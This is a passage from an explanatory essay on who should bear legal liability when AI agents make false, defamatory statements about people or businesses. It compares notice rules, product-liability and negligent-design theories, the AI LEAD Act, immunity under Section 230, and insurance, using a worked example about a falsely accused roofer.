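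The first two rows also hold only if every harmed firm recovers its loss. If only the 10% that discover the error sue, even a provider that is liable for everything would owe just $200,000 without checks, so it would stop checking. Damages of slightly more than three times the loss would make checking worthwhile again. The fixed awards in American credit-reporting law could have a similar effect, since people can claim them without proving a loss.

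### Liability as the speaker

The Munich judges treated the provider as the author of what its AI writes. American law may be heading the same way. Volokh reports in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"* that Goldberg, an expert on tort law (the law of civil wrongs), agrees with him that companies that offer language models are much more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms. Goldberg adds that the prospects for liability are in some ways less grim than Volokh supposes.

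Critics fear that providers will withdraw their services. In Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), Glyn Moody argues that Google might have to remove AI Overviews in Germany because nobody can make AI answers completely accurate. A company that offers little besides a chatbot might leave the country altogether. Moody also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks liability could make many current uses of AI agents unprofitable.

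Newspapers can't guarantee perfect accuracy either, and they continue to publish. The Munich order banned particular false claims after a complaint and awarded no damages, so it did not make Google pay for every mistake. In the worked example, full liability costs the provider 90 cents per summary. A service that can't earn that much may cause more harm than it is worth, or it may provide large benefits it can't charge for, such as the warnings. The objection is strongest in the second case.

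### Notice and correction

Volokh's 2023 article "Large Libel Models?" is the usual starting point for a narrower rule. He explains in an excerpt on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, how a company could block a particular falsehood without retraining its model. Someone complains that the AI has invented a quotation and a criminal charge. An employee confirms this with a quick search and adds the false claim to a table. A filter then checks each new answer against the table and removes any match before the user sees it.

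Volokh admits that the filter would miss some rewordings and block some harmless mentions of the person, so he would require only reasonable steps. He argues that a company that considers even this impossible should have to prove it, since it can evidently build a system that does well on a bar exam.

Volokh bases his legal argument on a comparison between AI companies and bookstores. A bookstore's staff haven't written the books and may not have read them, but the store can be liable for selling a book once it knows that the book contains a particular libel. He thinks an AI company should be at least as responsible, because it made the program that produced the statement. He also thinks the cost of investigating complaints is no excuse. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court treated a newspaper's failure to listen to tapes that might have disproved its story as evidence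 of actual malice.

He makes an exception for real disputes. If the AI accurately reports an accusation from a credible source, and the accused says the source is wrong, he is inclined to think the company shouldn't have to investigate. This protects true warnings, because a dishonest roofer can complain as easily as an honest one, and a provider that deleted every disputed accusation would soon have few warnings left. But if a newspaper's credible report about Acme was false, Acme would be left to pursue the newspaper.

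*AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law*, published in the journal of the James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, proposes a rule more favourable to providers. Providers would keep their Section 230 immunity unless the claimant met several conditions. For example, the user must not have asked for the falsehood, the complaint must identify the exact prompt and output, the claimant must show actual harm, and the provider must have failed to act within a reasonable time.

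The condition about the exact prompt would exclude many of the people who need the rule most, since Acme doesn't know what the homeowner typed.

Even under a generous notice rule, the firms in the worked example bear most of the harm, because 90% of them never find out about the error. Volokh, however, proposes notice mainly for claimants who must prove actual malice, and relies on negligent design for private figures.

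### Treating the agent as a defective product

A customer injured by a badly designed machine can often win by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Volokh applies this test to AI in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy). For instance, a program could check that its quotations exist, or stop using quotation marks if its quotations are usually wrong.

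The software could also recheck any answer that appears to accuse someone of misconduct. When Volokh asked GPT-4 for American law professors with criminal convictions, its answer named a real professor as having faced plagiarism allegations. He asked for details, and GPT-4 apologised and withdrew the claim. Volokh suggests that the software could run a similar follow-up query itself before showing the answer.

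Rechecking only the summaries that contain accusations would be much cheaper than rechecking all of them. If 20,000 of the million summaries in the example contained an accusation, rechecking those at 50 cents each would cost $10,000, plus the cost of finding them. Users would spend $60,000 to check the same summaries at $3 each. But a model may withdraw a true accusation as readily as a false one when someone questions it, so the recheck should use the sources rather than rely only on asking the model again.

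Volokh also noticed that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4, published in 2023, discussed many kinds of harmful output but did not mention libel, defamation or reputation. Failing to consider a risk can count as evidence of poor design. After several lawsuits, a provider could hardly claim today that it had not considered defamation.

The EU will soon apply stricter product liability rules to software, though they will do little for Acme. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers, and an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, which would help anyone who needs an AI provider's logs.

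Reputational loss falls outside the directive for three reasons.

- Only natural persons can claim, so companies such as Acme and the Munich publishers cannot.
- Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. A damaged reputation isn't on the list, and the directive's introduction says that purely economic losses and privacy violations do not create liability by themselves.
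- The introduction also says that information is not a product. A provider could argue that a false sentence is information, even if the software that wrote it is a product.

In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the older product liability directive that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed wrong health advice.

Libel victims who suffer medically recognised psychological harm might still have a claim, because the directive counts that harm as personal injury. If ChatGPT's story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered his sons had made him ill, he could argue under rules like these that the software was defective. He could then seek treatment costs and income lost through the illness, but probably not income lost because an employer believed the story. The directive does not change national defamation law or the GDPR, so people can still bring claims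 like those in Munich and Aachen.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill introduced by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley on 29 September 2025, would go further. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care in designing its system and, in some cases, for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it had taken every possible care.

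The bill could also cover the silent rejections that defamation law does not, because a claimant with a financial loss would not have to show that anybody read a false statement. It would bar terms that unreasonably limit liability, which might include the $1,000 limit that OpenAI sets for merchants. Under the bill, a court would have to dismiss the home-repair website from a case if the provider of its model was present and able to pay, unless the website had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

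Acme might still be unable to sue, because the bill's section on lawsuits lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, even though its headings mention harm to a "business or consumer" and its definition of a person includes companies. The bill also contains a declaration that it does not implicate "expressive speech", and a provider would quote that declaration in any case about a false sentence. Congress can't remove the constitutional requirement that public figures prove actual malice, which Volokh thinks should protect AI companies as it protects newspapers.

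Hawley defended the bill by comparing AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The comparison works for chatbots that harm their users. It doesn't address AI agents that warn users about third parties, where liability for false warnings could also suppress true ones.

### The user as principal

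Another approach treats the agent as the user's representative and makes the user, as principal, responsible for it. Gabison and Xian write that under American law a principal can be at fault for choosing an agent without reasonable care or for failing to supervise it. A principal with enough control over a human representative may also be liable for that person's wrongs without being at fault.

Holding the user responsible makes more sense for organizations than for homeowners. A property company that screens thousands of tenants can compare several agents, demand identity checks, and have an employee review each rejection. A homeowner who needs one roof can do little of this. Techdirt also cites Pew Research Center findings that users follow links less often once an AI has answered.

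American law doesn't normally make a homeowner compensate Acme for hiring someone else, even for a foolish reason. A user who repeats the accusation faces greater legal risk, and the Dallas Bar Association (2026) notes that future claimants might also sue whoever wrote the prompt. Even users who win might face large legal bills, because disputes about what someone knew often require expensive evidence.

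### Immunity

Volokh says perhaps the strongest argument for immunity is that an AI answer could be a useful first attempt that the user goes on to check. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, he compares such an answer to a tip given to the police. The law protects people who report an honest suspicion, even a mistaken one, because the police will investigate before acting.

He replies that many users will stop at the first answer. If an AI falsely reports that a doctor committed malpractice, a patient can simply choose another doctor, and if enough patients do this, it could ruin the practice. The more accurate AI becomes, the less reason users have to check. The doctor also lacks the safeguards that come with reports to the authorities, such as penalties for lying and a chance for the accused to respond.

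A second argument, from The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, is that even weak claims are expensive to defend, and juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was possible. Companies might respond by limiting what their AIs write about real people, which would also deprive users of accurate information. A new competitor may also be unable to pay for the good lawyers that OpenAI can afford.

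Volokh takes these concerns seriously but observes that other industries face them too. Carmakers are liable for defective driverless cars, even though liability may slow innovation. Defenders of immunity could answer that a car can kill someone, while a false statement damages only a reputation. In the worked example, immunity leaves society slightly better off than silence does, because the warnings are worth $2.5 million and the false accusations cost $2 million. But immunity gives the provider no reason to make the $500,000 check that would prevent most of the cost of the false accusations.

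Section 230 may already provide immunity for some systems. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2024) examines how protection may depend on a system's design. If an AI that quotes its sources word for word keeps more protection than one that paraphrases them, the law would encourage providers to quote. That would reduce distortion, but an agent could still quote a page about the wrong Acme.

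In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes new AI statutes in general, arguing that they tend to favour large companies and soon become outdated, while courts can adapt existing law. This argument counts as much against a statute giving AI companies special immunity as against one imposing special liability on them. It is less persuasive where existing law has a clear gap, as it does when an agent drops a business from a shortlist without telling anyone.

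### What legislators may do next

The AI LEAD Act will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Similar proposals are likely to follow. A draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office already uses the same headings on developer and deployer liability. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing bills that also cover company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

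The most relevant proposal may be Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. How much it would help Acme depends on whether it lets companies sue and covers lost business.

Senate negotiators have discussed a different bill, which would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. That requirement would not cover a false statement about a roofer. But Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. If the final wording also covered ordinary state negligence and defamation law, Acme could lose claims it has now without gaining any protection in return.

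In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act gives no right to compensation to a business that an AI agent misdescribes.

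### Insurance

Insurance can preserve or remove a provider's incentive to check. In the worked example, an insurer covering a fully liable provider would expect to pay $2 million a year without checks and $400,000 with them. If its premiums reflect the difference, the provider can save $1.6 million in premiums by spending $500,000 on checks. If every customer pays the same premium, the provider saves nothing by checking.

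Some insurers prefer not to cover the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. One applies only to "personal and advertising injury", the part of a general business policy that normally covers libel and disparagement of another firm's products.

These clauses probably matter more to deployers than to large providers. The standard policy already excludes most such claims against publishers and internet search companies, so they must buy specialised cover or pay claims themselves. A home-repair website might have assumed that its general policy would cover a false statement by its booking assistant. If the policy excludes such statements, the website has a reason to ask the provider for better identity checks or a promise to cover any claims. It might also tell the assistant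 never to mention lawsuits, but that would also suppress true warnings.

An exclusion gives a very small company less reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it owns. If the website has $50,000 in assets, a $1 million judgment is no worse for it than a $50,000 one, and Acme could collect at most $50,000. Volokh worries that providers may be unable to buy libel insurance, which the richest could survive but their smaller competitors might not. A legislature could require deployers to carry insurance for such claims, but that would work only if insurers sold it at a price small firms could afford.
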